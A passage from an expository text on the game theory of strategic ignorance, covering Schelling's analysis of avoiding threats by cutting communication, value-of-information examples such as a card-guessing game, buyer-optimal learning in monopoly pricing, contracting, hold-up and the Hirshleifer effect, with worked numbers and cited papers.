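Being hard to reach is dangerous for the victim unless messages are so unreliable that the extortionist doesn't bother to make the threat. The victim is worst off just short of that threshold. Lowering the chance that the threat arrives from 100% to 30% doubles the victim's average loss, because the extortionist still makes the threat and the victim usually misses the chance to pay.

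Schelling analysed a more general model, in which a threat can fail for any reason, including poor communication, and the threatener can commit to carrying it out with only some probability. This reduces the threatener's average loss when a threat fails. In the example above, a 40% chance of losing 20 is an average loss of 8, so a probability just above 40% is enough to make the victim pay. The extortionist's average loss after a failed message then falls from 2 to about 0.8, and the threshold falls from 20% to about 9%. The victim therefore has to make the channel even less reliable.

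### When cutting the channel works

The victim has to cut off communication before the extortionist commits to the threat. Schelling warned that it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat that already binds the sender. A victim who leaves town after the message is sent will lose 20, when he could have stayed to receive it and paid 8.

The extortionist must also know that the channel doesn't work. Suppose the message has only a 10% chance of arriving but the extortionist thinks the chance is 90%. The extortionist expects to gain 7 and makes the threat, but on average the extortionist loses 1 and the victim loses 18.8. Both would have been better off if the victim had advertised the problem.

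In Schelling's account, a person who destroys a communication channel to avoid a threat may deter it even if the motive is obvious, because the threatener cares only whether the message would get through. Feigning madness, by contrast, fails if the other side recognises the performance.

Schelling's advice to soldiers facing a riot shows how hard it can be to convince others that their messages are not getting through. A crowd can intimidate local police without saying much, since the officers know their neighbours and will have to live among them afterwards. Soldiers from elsewhere are harder to threaten, but the rioters have to realise this, or they may commit themselves to a threat that the soldiers never notice. Schelling therefore wanted the soldiers to keep moving, avoid eye contact, not blush at jeers and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another. Uniforms help with this,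 and he suggested that the soldiers wear masks, at least figuratively.

Schelling thought that the federal troops sent to Little Rock might have owed some of their immunity to being outsiders in this sense. That is plausible, but he also mentioned that outsiders leave when the trouble is over, which gives a crowd fewer chances to punish them later. This example isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

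The rule about timing has an exception when the threatener doesn't have to punish a person who never received the message. A driver who sees a police officer's signal and ignores it is defying the officer, who then has to respond, but a driver who avoids looking at the officer may seem merely stupid and get away with it. Schelling noted that children are good at avoiding a parent's warning glance for the same reason. The parent has already sent the message, but doesn't have to punish a child who evidently didn't see it.

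An extortionist in the same position would lose nothing if a message did not arrive, so c would be 0 in the formula and any chance of arrival would make the threat worthwhile. However, the extortionist would need proof of delivery, so the victim would have good reason not to sign for the letter.

### What a dead channel costs

A listener who cannot receive messages misses warnings as well as threats. Schelling used "threat" for a promise to do something the speaker would rather not do when the time came, and "warning" for information about what the speaker would want to do anyway. A threat usually helps the speaker at the listener's expense, whereas a true warning can save both from a result that neither wants.

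Suppose there is a probability w that Column has landed badly and cannot walk. If Row's receiver works, Row hears when this has happened and does all the walking, so Row expects 7(1 − w) + 4w. If Row has broken the receiver, Row waits, and Column never arrives if unable to walk, so Row expects 10(1 − w). Breaking the receiver is better only if w is below 3/7. The limit is this high because a missed rescue is assumed to be worth 0 to Row. If it is worth −100, breaking the receiver is better only if w is below 3/107, or about 3%.

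Someone who can't receive threats can't receive promises either. Schelling imagines a man with six bullets holding up twenty people. They could make him surrender by threatening to rush him, but perhaps only if they also promised to spare his life. If he understands only a foreign language, they can't threaten him, which helps him as long as they do nothing. But they also can't promise to spare him, so if they decide to rush him anyway, he has no chance to accept terms that both sides would have preferred.

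People who cannot talk can sometimes coordinate by going to the most obvious place. On one of Schelling's parachutist maps, seven out of eight people chose the bridge. This depends on the map having one conspicuous feature, and it can still waste effort. Two parachutists who land close together may both walk to a distant house because neither knows the other is nearby. Schelling concluded that a player who needs to cooperate can't simply switch off a hearing aid to avoid unwelcome demands, because complete silence may make a good agreement impossible.

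Being unable to communicate also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a threat fails, the commitment is the threatener's only remaining reason to carry it out, and both sides would like to find a way out. Schelling thought that they might fail to find one even if they could talk, since different ways out would favour different sides and the threatener might still have a reputation to protect. If they can't talk, they can't negotiate a way out at all, which is one reason rival governments set up crisis hotlines. The buyer who sent a messenger and then became unreachable has a similar problem. If the buyer discovers on Thursday that the seller has signed a letter demanding $19,000, it is too late to change the messenger's instructions.

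A party that blocks only some messages can lose less than one that blocks them all. Schelling describes a firm that hires a collection agency and can then make demands of its debtors without listening to their pleas or threats. He also describes trade negotiators who are authorized to discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. Another country cannot pressure them with threats about other tariffs, because they have no authority to consider those tariffs, but they can still discuss cheese and cars.

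He gives numbers for a similar case in which a narrow agenda helps one party. Two projects each cost 3, and each is worth 2 to A and 4 to B. Only one party can carry out each project, and neither can pay the other. If they discuss the projects separately, B will carry out both, because A would lose on either one. A gets 4 and B gets 8 − 6 = 2. If B can link the projects and threaten to abandon both unless A does one, A will agree, since 4 − 3 = 1 is better than nothing, and B will get 5. A therefore gains 3 from being unable to discuss the projects together. The same restriction would hurt A if neither project were worth doing alone. For example, if each were worth 2 to both parties, neither party would spend 3 on a single project, and they would have to discuss the projects together to agree to do one each.

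## Models of choosing not to know

A and B have 100 units of money to divide. Each demands a whole number from 0 to 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. B first decides, in full view of A, whether to see A's demand before making their own. A then makes a demand, and B makes theirs.

If B chooses to see A's demand, B can do no better than ask for whatever A has left, so A can demand 99 and leave B with 1. A might even demand all 100, since B would then get nothing whatever B asked for, and might ask for 0. But B might also ask for 50 out of annoyance, which would leave A with nothing too. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, prove that A demands either 99 or 100 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium in pure strategies, so B gets at most 1.

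If B chooses not to see the other player's demand, demanding 99 is no longer safe, because B can't adjust to it. Suppose each expects the other to demand 50. Then each does best by demanding 50 too, since asking for more would bring nothing and asking for less would bring less. Through strategic ignorance, B gets 50 instead of 0 or 1.

However, all 101 exact splits are equilibria for the same reason, including 60–40 and 99–1. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand everything and get nothing. In other equilibria, the demands sometimes add up to more than 100. For example, if each asks for 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, each expects to get 40, and one time in nine they both get nothing. B gets 1 by looking, so B gains 49 by not looking if people expect an equal split, 39 if they expect A to get 60, and nothing if they expect whoever speaks first to get 99.

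Poulsen and Roos assume the equal split. Apart from the hopeless pair, it is the only pure equilibrium that pays both players the same, so it stands out, as the bridge did to Schelling's parachutists. The assumption seems reasonable for strangers in a laboratory, where most of their B players eventually learned to refuse the information. It is less obviously right for, say, a landlord and a tenant in a town where landlords usually get the better deal.

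A also has to see B refuse to look. If A knows that B has decided whether to look but doesn't know what B decided, looking can't hurt B, because it doesn't affect A's demand and lets B adjust to it. A therefore expects B to look and demands 99 or 100. The result is the same if B decides after A has named a number.

### A guessing game

In the demand game, the information is about the other player's move, but a player can also lose by learning a fact about the world. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game they credit to Bassan and colleagues. A card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. A names a colour aloud, and then B names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2, whether or not it is correct. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets 0.

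If neither player has seen the card, B gets 2 by copying A and an average of 6 × 1/2 = 3 by contradicting A, so B contradicts A and each expects 3. If both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets 2.

Now suppose that only A has seen the card, and B knows this. If A names the true colour, B will copy it, and each gets 2. Lying some of the time doesn't help A. If B ever contradicted A, A would do best to name the true colour every time, and B would then do better to copy. B therefore always copies, and each gets 2 in every equilibrium. If A has seen the card without B suspecting it, B contradicts A as before, so A names the true colour and gets 6.

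| Who has seen the card | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only A, and B knows | 2 | 2 |
| Only A, and B does not suspect it | 6 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 4 |

The *value of information* to a player is the player's equilibrium payoff with the information minus the payoff without it. For A, this value is 2 − 3 = −1. A gains 3 by looking secretly, but only because B is mistaken about which game they are playing. In the last row, whether A knows that B has seen the card makes no difference, because A speaks first and has no useful way to react.

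The players get a total of 6 when their answers differ and only 4 when they match. They give different answers when neither has seen the card. But if A has seen it and B knows that, B has reason to copy A's answer, which leaves both with less.

In *'I Don't Want to Know!'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) used examples to show that information can produce almost any pattern of winners and losers. In the card game, information helps only B if B receives it, and hurts both players if A receives it openly. In the demand game, letting B see the number helps only A. If two friends lose each other in a railway station, both gain when one learns where the other is standing. Bassan and colleagues do not consider these results paradoxical, because the outcome of a game depends on what the players know about one another's knowledge as well as what they know about the card.

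### An informant who is not playing

Shmuel Zamir, to whom the card game is partly credited, had earlier studied a related problem. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) considers someone outside a game, the "maven", who knows something that matters to the players and can choose what to tell them. The maven's *inducible set* contains every outcome that the maven can make the only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. The equilibrium must be unique because the set is meant to measure the maven's power to manipulate the game. If there were several, the maven would depend on the players choosing the one the maven wants.

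Suppose a maven has seen the card, and the players always know whom the maven has told. If the maven tells nobody, each player expects 3. If the maven tells A, or both players, each gets 2. If the maven tells only B, A expects 1 and B expects 4. Vaguer hints make other payoffs possible. If the maven gives B a hint that is right 80% of the time, B copies A when the hint agrees with A and contradicts A when it doesn't, so A expects 1.6 and B expects 3.4. But the maven cannot bring about 6 for A and 0 for B, because B would have to be wrong about what A knows.

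Kamien and colleagues also define the value of the maven's information and give a formula for it in terms of the inducible set. The maven can profit from the information without revealing it to anyone. In the card game, B would pay up to 1 to learn the colour, but A would pay up to 2 to keep B from learning it, so the maven could earn more by charging A for not telling B.

### When knowing more is safe

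In 1997, Bassan and colleagues named zero-sum games in which the players have common beliefs as the only class of games without these effects. Even in those games, a player is safe only if no one else learns the same information, and can still end up worse off if the opponent learns it too.

Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give an example with two versions of a game. Suppose the versions are equally likely. A chooses Top or Bottom while B chooses Left or Right, and B then pays A the amount shown:

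| | B chooses Left | B chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **A chooses Bottom** | 0 | 0 in version one, 1 in version two |

If neither player knows the version, A can guarantee an average of 1/3 by choosing Top a third of the time. If only A knows it, A can choose Top in version one and Bottom in version two. B then pays 1 with probability 1/2 whichever column B chooses, so A gets an average of 1/2, even if B knows that A has the information. But if both know the version, B chooses Right in version one and pays nothing, while in version two A can guarantee only 1/2. A's average falls to 1/4, which is less than the 1/3 A can guarantee when neither knows.

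Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel report a theorem by Pęski that gives an exact condition for when one arrangement of information is at least as good for a player as another in every zero-sum game. When the two players' signals are independent given the true state, this holds if and only if the first arrangement makes the player's own signal the same or less noisy and the opponent's the same or noisier.

The condition about common beliefs matters because, without it, openly gaining information can hurt a player even when money only changes hands. Suppose A thinks a face-down card is red with probability 70%, B thinks it is black with probability 70%, and they are about to bet 10 on it at even odds. Each expects to gain 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If A now looks at the card in front of B, B will refuse to bet, since A would go ahead only if the card were red. A loses the chance to make a bet that seemed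 to be worth 4, and would rather not have looked.

In later work on positive value, Bassan and colleagues study games in which information is good for everybody. They require that, with the extra information, one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player at once. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. The two friends in the station satisfy the condition if they care only about meeting. A lone decision-maker always satisfies it, so Blackwell's theorem is a special case.

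The card game fails the condition because A's best result gives A 6 and B 0, while B's best result gives A 0 and B 6. Bassan and colleagues also show that the condition cannot be relaxed very far. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single combination is best for all players, there is a game with that range in which a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Information does not do harm in every such game, and in zero-sum games it need not hurt the player who gets it.

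### Small changes in information

Bertschinger and colleagues seem to contradict the result about zero-sum games. They study the *marginal* value of information, which is the change in a player's expected payoff per unit of information when the noise in a signal changes very slightly. They prove that, unless there are limits on how the signal may change, in practically every game, including zero-sum games, some small change gives a player more information but a lower payoff.

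The conflict is mostly about what counts as more information. Bertschinger and colleagues allow any numerical measure, and their main example is mutual information, the average amount that a signal reveals about something, in units such as bits. For the driver choosing between the mountain pass and the valley, a report that is right about the pass 80% of the time contains about 0.28 bits and gives an average payoff of 7. A report that is right about the pass only 75% of the time but also reveals whether a coin in another town landed heads contains about 1.19 bits, yet the average payoff falls to 6.75. The second report is not more informative in Blackwell's sense, because adding noise to it could not produce the first.

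So the theorem holds for a great many games partly because it also allows changes that would make a lone driver worse off. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that economists had objected for this reason to measuring information by a single number. Their leader-follower calculations bear more directly on strategic ignorance. When the follower sees the leader's move through a noisy signal, a slight improvement in the signal can help both, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense, depending on how noisy it was before.

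A clearer example of a player who benefits from a little information and suffers from more comes from Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*. They add an "oracle" to an ordinary game. A can pay the oracle for a chance of learning which move B has actually chosen. The oracle either reveals the truth or stays silent. In one of their games, A wants to match B, B wants to avoid a match, and B can also stay out:

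| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses 1** | 4, −1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses 2** | 0, 2 | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

With no oracle, both players choose between 1 and 2 at random. A's expected payoff is 2 and B's is 1/2. If A always learned B's choice, B would lose 1 by playing, so B would stay out and both would get 0.

Suppose first that the oracle is free and answers with a fixed probability I, which B knows. B's expected payoff from playing is 1/2 × (1 − I) − I, which is positive as long as I is below 1/3. If B plays, A's expected payoff is 2(1 − I) + 4I = 2 + 2I. A therefore expects 2.6 when I is 30%, but gets nothing when I is 40% because B stays out.

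If A can choose how much information to buy, B has to guess how much that will be from the price. In one family of prices that Young and Belmonte use, a probability I of an answer costs cI², where a lower c means cheaper information. Their formulas give the following results:

| Price c | Chance of an answer that A buys | How often B plays | A's payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | always | 2.10 |
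| 3 | 33% | always | 2.33 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 17% | 0.39 |

When the price c is high, A buys a little information and gains from it. When c is below 3, A would want to buy more than a one-third chance if B always played, but B would then stop playing. In equilibrium, B stays out just often enough that A has no reason to buy more than a one-third chance. As c falls further, B stays out more often, and below about 2.6, A would be better off if the oracle did not exist.

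A can do better than complete ignorance, though. Suppose c is 1 and A can visibly limit the chance of an answer to 30%. A then pays 0.09, B always plays, and A ends up with 2.51, compared with 2 with no oracle and 0.78 with no limit on how much A can buy.

### Comparing games with several equilibria

Each version of the card game has unique equilibrium payoffs, so the effect of information on them is clear. In the demand game, however, B's equilibrium payoff is 0 or 1 after looking and anything from 0 to 100 after not looking. The value of seeing A's demand can therefore be anywhere from −100 to +1, depending on which equilibria one compares.

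One solution is to compare the best equilibria for the player in question. Whitmeyer (2020) does this in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* for games in which an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver then acts on it. The results of a test become public before the sender chooses the message. The receiver learns something from the test, but it may also lead the sender to reveal less.

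Whitmeyer proves that the test can't hurt a receiver who cares about the message only for what it reveals if there are only two possible states of the world, but that it can if there are at least three states and the receiver has at least three actions. These results describe a receiver who always ends up in the most favourable equilibrium. In the demand game, the same rule would have B compare 1 with 100, optimistically assuming that B will get everything by looking away.

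The theorem about games where information is good for everybody has a similar gap. Bassan and colleagues prove that the best combination of payoffs is an equilibrium, but the players may not reach it. For example, the friends in the station may both know there are two cafés and still wait in different ones.

Bertschinger and colleagues instead start from the equilibrium the players are in and follow it as the noise changes slightly. They consider this an advantage for a regulator, who can observe current play and doesn't have to guess which equilibrium people would choose in a new game. This is a sensible way to decide whether to make a signal a little clearer. It helps B less, because B has to choose between seeing A's number and not seeing it, and may have no existing pattern of play to start from.

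### Looking in secret

Suppose A has promised not to look at the card, and B believes it. A expects 3 by keeping the promise but gets 6 by breaking it, so B has good reason to wonder whether A will keep it.

Let π be the probability, in B's view, that A has looked. If A names the true colour after looking and guesses without looking, A is wrong with probability (1 − π)/2. B then expects 3(1 − π) from contradicting A and 2 from copying, so B contradicts only if π is below 1/3. In that case, A gets 6 after looking and 3 on average after not looking. If π is above 1/3, B copies and A gets 2 whether or not it has looked.

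Neyman's claim that information doesn't hurt the player who has it is right here in one sense. For any given level of suspicion, an A who has looked does at least as well as an A who hasn't. The harm to A comes from an increase in B's suspicion, say from 30% to 40%, which also reduces an innocent A's payoff from 3 to 2.

The mere opportunity to look can therefore be harmful. Suppose A could look without reducing its payoff and without B noticing, and B knows this. If B contradicted A, A would certainly look, and B would do better to copy. So B always copies and each gets 2. An A who refuses on principle to look also gets 2, unless B has some way of knowing about the refusal.

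A would therefore benefit if looking were harder. Suppose a secret look costs k, where k is less than 3. In equilibrium, A looks a third of the time, which makes B indifferent between copying and contradicting, and B contradicts with probability k/3. A gets 2 + k/3 on average, which is 2.2 if looking costs 0.6 and 2.5 if it costs 1.5. If looking costs more than 3, A never looks and gets 3. If A could look for free, A would pay up to 1 for a locked box to put the card in, as long as B could see the lock and knew that A had no key.

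The temptation to look secretly is weaker in the demand game, because if A demands 50 as expected, a B who looks will also demand 50 and gain nothing. Suppose A assigns probability π to B having looked and expects B to demand 50 otherwise. Demanding 99 brings A 99π on average and demanding 50 brings 50 for certain, so A should demand 50 unless π is above 50/99, or about 51%.

But looking can't hurt B if A never finds out, and it helps whenever A makes an unexpected demand. If A asks for 60 by mistake, B can take 40 after looking, but would otherwise ask for 50 and get nothing. Poulsen and Roos assume that players never choose an option that can do worse than another but never better, so B always looks secretly. A expects this and demands at least 99. The players split equally only if B is willing to forgo the small advantage of looking and A trusts B to do so.

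## Models of buyers and employers who gain by knowing less

A buyer can lose by knowing too much about their own tastes, because a seller who expects well-informed customers may charge more. In *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, Roesler and Szentes (2017) work out how much a buyer should learn about an item before a seller with no competitors names a take-it-or-leave-it price.

Suppose the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the item costs the seller nothing to produce. The buyer first gets free information about the valuation, for example from an app that collects reviews. The seller knows how accurate the information is, but not what the buyer learned. The buyer buys if the estimated valuation is at least the price.

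A buyer who learns the exact valuation accepts a price p with probability 1 − p. The seller's revenue is p(1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.5, where the seller gets 0.25 and the buyer gets 0.125. A buyer who learns nothing has an estimate of 0.5, so the seller charges 0.5 and the buyer gets 0 on average.

Now suppose the buyer learns only whether the valuation is above 0.618. The buyer's estimate is 0.809 if it is and 0.309 if it isn't. The seller can charge 0.309 and always sell, or charge 0.809 and sell 38.2% of the time, and either price brings in 0.309 on average. At the lower price, the buyer gains 0.5 − 0.309 = 0.191 on average. Both sides do better than when the buyer knows the exact valuation, because no sale is lost.

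| What the buyer learns | Price | Chance of a sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Whether the valuation is above 0.618 | 0.309 | 100% | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| The best partial information | 0.204 | 100% | 0.296 | 0.204 |
| Everything | 0.5 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

A buyer with the best partial information buys no matter what the estimate turns out to be. About one time in five, the item is worth less to the buyer than the price. The information never improves the buyer's decision and helps only by making the seller charge less.

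### Why the seller ends up indifferent

The seller will never charge less than the buyer's lowest possible estimate, so a low price requires some low estimates. But the estimates must average 0.5, so some must also be high, and too many high ones would tempt the seller to raise the price. For the seller to prefer selling to everyone at 0.204, the chance of an estimate of at least s can't exceed 0.204/s, because otherwise the seller would earn more by charging s.

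The best information for the buyer uses all of this allowance. The seller makes a sale half the time at a price of 0.407 and a third of the time at 0.611, and every price from 0.204 to about 0.87 brings in the same average revenue, 0.204. This reasoning alone would allow the buyer to push the price down to about 0.187, but the buyer would then have to be certain of a valuation of 1 about 19% of the time, which is impossible when valuations are spread evenly.

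An indifferent seller could charge 0.87 and leave the buyer with nothing. Roesler and Szentes assume the seller picks the lowest price, which the buyer can guarantee at little cost by having slightly vaguer information. If every estimate moves 1% of the way towards 0.5, the lowest price rises only to 0.207 and becomes strictly the seller's best choice.

The seller has to observe how much the buyer learned, but Roesler and Szentes prove that the information that is best for the buyer always gives the seller the lowest profit possible under any information the buyer could have.

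### When the seller cannot see how much the buyer learned

Suppose the seller charges 0.204, expecting the buyer to have the best partial information. A buyer who can secretly learn more will check whether the item is worth at least 0.204, because Neyman's result implies that secret information can't hurt the buyer when the price is fixed. A seller who foresees this has no reason to keep the price at 0.204.

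Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021), in *Learning Before Trading*, study the version in which the seller sets a price without seeing what the buyer chose to learn. If learning is free, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer learns everything and the seller charges 0.5. The other equilibria are all worse for both players. In the worst one, the buyer has the same partial information that was best when the seller could see the buyer's choice, but the seller charges 0.715 instead of 0.204. The seller still earns 0.204 on average, and the buyer gains 0.041. The buyer has no reason to learn more, because the information already shows whether the valuation is above 0.715.

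Their main result is that play converges to this worst equilibrium as the cost of learning falls to zero. They prove this for a broad class of valuations and learning costs, provided that extra information always costs something.

To see why, suppose the buyer could predict the price. The only information worth paying for would be whether to buy. It would lead the buyer to one of two estimates of the good's value, and the seller would charge one of those two amounts. If the price equaled the lower estimate, the buyer would always buy, so the information would be useless. If it equaled the higher estimate, the buyer would gain nothing by buying. Either way, the buyer should not have paid for the information.

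The buyer therefore learns only if the price is unpredictable. A seller who randomises must earn the same from every price they might set, which requires the same pattern of buyer estimates as before. That pattern persists as the cost of learning shrinks, and when learning is free, only the worst equilibrium has it.

In one of Ravid and colleagues' examples, the cost of information is k times the variance of the buyer's estimates. Their equilibrium strategies imply the following payoffs:

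| Cost of learning | Seller's price | Buyer's payoff after paying to learn | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | random, from 0.23 to 0.73 | 0.071 | 0.233 |
| k = 0.37 | 0.715 about half the time, otherwise random from 0.20 to 0.87 | 0.053 | 0.204 |
| k close to 0 | almost always 0.715 | 0.041 | 0.204 |
| Buyer already knows everything | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Over this range, the buyer does worse as information gets cheaper. Ravid and colleagues conclude that having information can be much better than having cheap access to it. If the item costs the seller 0.5 or more to produce, trade disappears as learning becomes nearly free, even though a fully informed buyer would sometimes buy.

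They suggest this might help explain why experienced traders get better prices than novices, and cite a finding that frequent bond traders pay less than infrequent traders for the same bond on the same day. The finding is consistent with their explanation, but dealers may also offer regular customers better prices to keep their business.

### Posting the price first, or letting an algorithm advise

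The order of moves matters a lot. Suppose the seller must post a price before the buyer decides whether to pay 0.04 to learn their exact valuation. At a price p below 0.5, learning saves the buyer p²/2 on average by preventing bad purchases, so the buyer won't learn if p is below about 0.283. The seller can charge 0.283 and sell every time, which earns more than the 0.25 available from a buyer who learns. The uninformed buyer gains 0.217 on average, more than a fully informed buyer would.

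The buyer gets this low price because the seller wants to discourage learning. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) makes the same point about earlier models in which a seller offers a menu of qualities and can't write a contract about what the consumer learns. Consumers in those models profit at the seller's expense even from information they could acquire but don't have. This time, nobody has to observe the buyer's ignorance.

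A seller of several products can also influence what a buyer learns by choosing which products to sell together. In *Bundling against Learning* (2025), the seller offers a series of bundles, each containing the previous one, and the buyer learns in a way that makes their estimates for all the goods rise and fall together.

A buyer can also rely on an algorithm whose rule the seller knows. Ichihashi and Smolin (2025) show in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* that the best algorithm for the buyer sometimes gives advice that is wrong once the price is set, because this makes the seller charge less.

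With the uniform valuation, for example, an algorithm could always recommend buying at a price of 0.125, but at any other price p recommend it only if the valuation is above 2p. A buyer advised not to buy would expect the item to be worth p on average, and so would gain nothing by ignoring the advice. At any other price the seller can get at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the seller may as well charge 0.125, and the buyer gets 0.375. If the seller charged 0.25 and the item was worth 0.4, the algorithm would advise against a good purchase. A buyer who could secretly get a second opinion would take it, and the threat of such advice would no longer keep the price down.

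*Sequentially Optimal Pricing under Informational Robustness* (Li, Libgober and Mu, 2022) studies the problem facing a seller who doesn't know how the buyer learns. In each period, the seller sets a price to do as well as possible if the buyer learns in the way that hurts the seller most.

### Ignorance before signing a contract

A contractor can gain in a similar way. Suppose a job is worth 10 to an employer and will cost the contractor either 2 or 8, with equal probability. If the contractor always knows the cost in advance, the employer's best offer is 2, which the contractor accepts half the time. The employer gets 4 on average and the contractor gets 0. If the contractor never knows the cost, the employer offers 5, and the contractor again gets 0 on average.

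If the contractor knows the cost 75% of the time and the employer can't tell when, an offer of 2 brings the employer 3 on average and an offer of 8 brings 2. The contractor accepts an offer of 5 unless he knows that the cost is 8, so that offer brings 5 × 0.625 = 3.125. The employer offers 5, and the contractor expects to gain 3 × 0.375 = 1.125. A contractor who knows that the cost is low benefits from looking like one who doesn't know. But if the chance of knowing rises above about 77%, the employer goes back to offering 2.

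Kessler (1998), in *The Value of Ignorance*, proved that in a standard contracting model with two possible states, a contractor gains from the possibility of remaining uninformed, so there is no equilibrium in which the contractor is perfectly informed, even if information is free. The contractor gains only if the employer knows how likely the contractor is to be informed but not whether the contractor is informed on this occasion. In the example, the employer gets 3.125, instead of the 4 it could get from a contractor who is always informed.

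### Employers who cannot check an excuse

An employer may also benefit from ignorance, because it can make a threat of dismissal credible. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that cheaper information about a worker's performance can weaken the worker's incentives by making it harder for the employer to commit to such threats.

Suppose half of all workers are capable, and each worker knows whether they are. A capable worker succeeds at a first task 90% of the time with effort and 40% without it. An incapable worker succeeds 20% of the time either way. Keeping the job adds 10 to a worker's payoff, and making an effort subtracts 3. After the first task, the employer decides whether to keep the worker for a second and final one, on which nobody has a reason to make an effort.

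If the employer sees only success or failure, and capable workers make an effort, a worker who fails has an 11% chance of being capable. A replacement has a 50% chance, so the employer dismisses anyone who fails. Effort therefore raises a capable worker's chance of keeping the job by 50 percentage points. This increase is worth 5 to the worker, which is more than the cost of effort.

If the employer can find out for free why a worker failed, it will keep any failed worker who turns out to be capable, even a lazy one, because the first task is over and a replacement might be worse. Capable workers realise this and stop making an effort, so the average success rate on the first task falls from 55% to 30%. Better selection raises the success rate on the second task only from 33.5% to 34%, so the employer would much rather not be able to investigate.

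If investigating is free, the employer's promise not to do it isn't enough, because after a failure the employer would want to know whether the worker is worth keeping. But the worker is probably incapable, so in this example investigating raises the expected success rate on the second task by only about one percentage point. A modest cost would be enough to stop the employer from investigating.

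In this model, the worker must know about the employer's ignorance. That ignorance leaves capable workers worse off, with 9 − 3 = 6 instead of 10. It makes no difference to incapable workers, who keep their jobs only if they succeed by luck. Crémer briefly applied the idea to the theory of the firm, where it suggests one reason a company might prefer an outside supplier, whose excuses it can't check, to a division of its own. The argument depends on the employer wanting to forgive some failures. If the employer would dismiss every worker who failed, whatever it knew about them, more information would not weaken the threat of dismissal.

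### Hidden investment and the hold-up problem

Suppose a manufacturer buys a part from the only supplier, which can make it at no cost. The part is worth 4 to the manufacturer, or 10 if the manufacturer first spends 3 on improving its own product. The investment would raise the total gain from 4 to 7. But if the supplier can see what the part is worth to the manufacturer, it will charge that full amount, and the manufacturer won't recover the 3. The manufacturer therefore doesn't invest, and the supplier gets 4. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

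Hiding the investment doesn't help if the supplier makes a single final offer. A supplier who was sure the manufacturer had not invested would charge 4, which would make investing worthwhile, while one who was sure it had invested would charge 10, which would make investing a mistake. In equilibrium, the manufacturer invests 40% of the time and the supplier charges 10 half the time. On average, the manufacturer still gets 0 and the supplier still gets 4.

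Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, found that if the supplier can make repeated offers in quick succession, the buyer invests efficiently and the supplier takes all the surplus. In the example, the supplier's payoff would rise from 4 towards 7. After the buyer rejects a high price, the supplier is tempted to try a lower one, so it can't hold out for 10 as it could with a single offer.

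The supplier therefore gains from being unable to see the investment, as long as the manufacturer knows the supplier can't see it. The manufacturer is no worse off, because it gets 0 either way.

The manufacturer can also gain if the marginal cost of investment rises with the amount invested. In Krähmer's (2024) *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, the buyer chooses the probability f of having the high valuation, at a cost that in this example would be 3f + κf²/2. When κ is 0, the manufacturer gets nothing, as before. When κ is 5 it gets 0.4, and when κ is 7.5 it gets 0.6 and invests efficiently. The supplier gets 4 in each case.

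The rising cost helps because it limits how much the manufacturer would secretly increase its investment in response to a low price, so the supplier can set a price of 4 more often. Krähmer also considers a buyer who pays for information instead of investment and has only two possible valuations. Higher costs hurt this buyer, whereas the buyer in the uniform example above did better with k at 1 than with almost free learning.

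## Models of agreement before positions are known

Two farmers know that a storm will destroy exactly one of their harvests, each worth 100, and they think each farm is equally likely to be hit. If they agree now to split the surviving harvest equally, each will have 50 for certain. Otherwise one will have 100 and the other nothing.

Suppose each farmer's payoff is the square root of the money he receives. Sharing gives each of them √50, or about 7.07. Without sharing, each gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5, so both sign.

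If a forecaster announces which farm the storm will hit before the farmers have signed, the farmer who will be spared refuses to share, because refusing gives a utility of 10 and sharing gives only 7.07. Before the announcement, each farmer therefore has an expected utility of 5. Both would prefer that the forecaster say nothing, and each would give up as much as 25 of their 50 to ensure it, since √25 is 5.

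Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971) argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that risk-averse people would pay an outsider not to reveal such a fact before they had traded. Once they have traded, the forecast is harmless because the contract is already in place. It is also harmless if the farmers care only about the average amount of money they receive, since they then gain nothing from sharing.

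A farmer who hears the forecast in secret signs the sharing agreement only when about to lose, and averages (10 + 7.07)/2 = 8.54, while the other farmer averages 3.54. But if the other farmer knows about the forecast, an offer to share reveals that the farmer making it will lose, so nobody signs and both average 5 again.

In Hirshleifer's main example, knowledge also benefits someone who holds it privately but not a group that shares it. Everyone has the same amount of corn now and will have either 200 or 80 units next year, depending on the weather. If only one person learns which it will be, that person can sell claims that are about to become worthless, which raises their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.54, because people with identical holdings have no reason to trade. People may therefore spend real resources to discover something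 of no use to the community.

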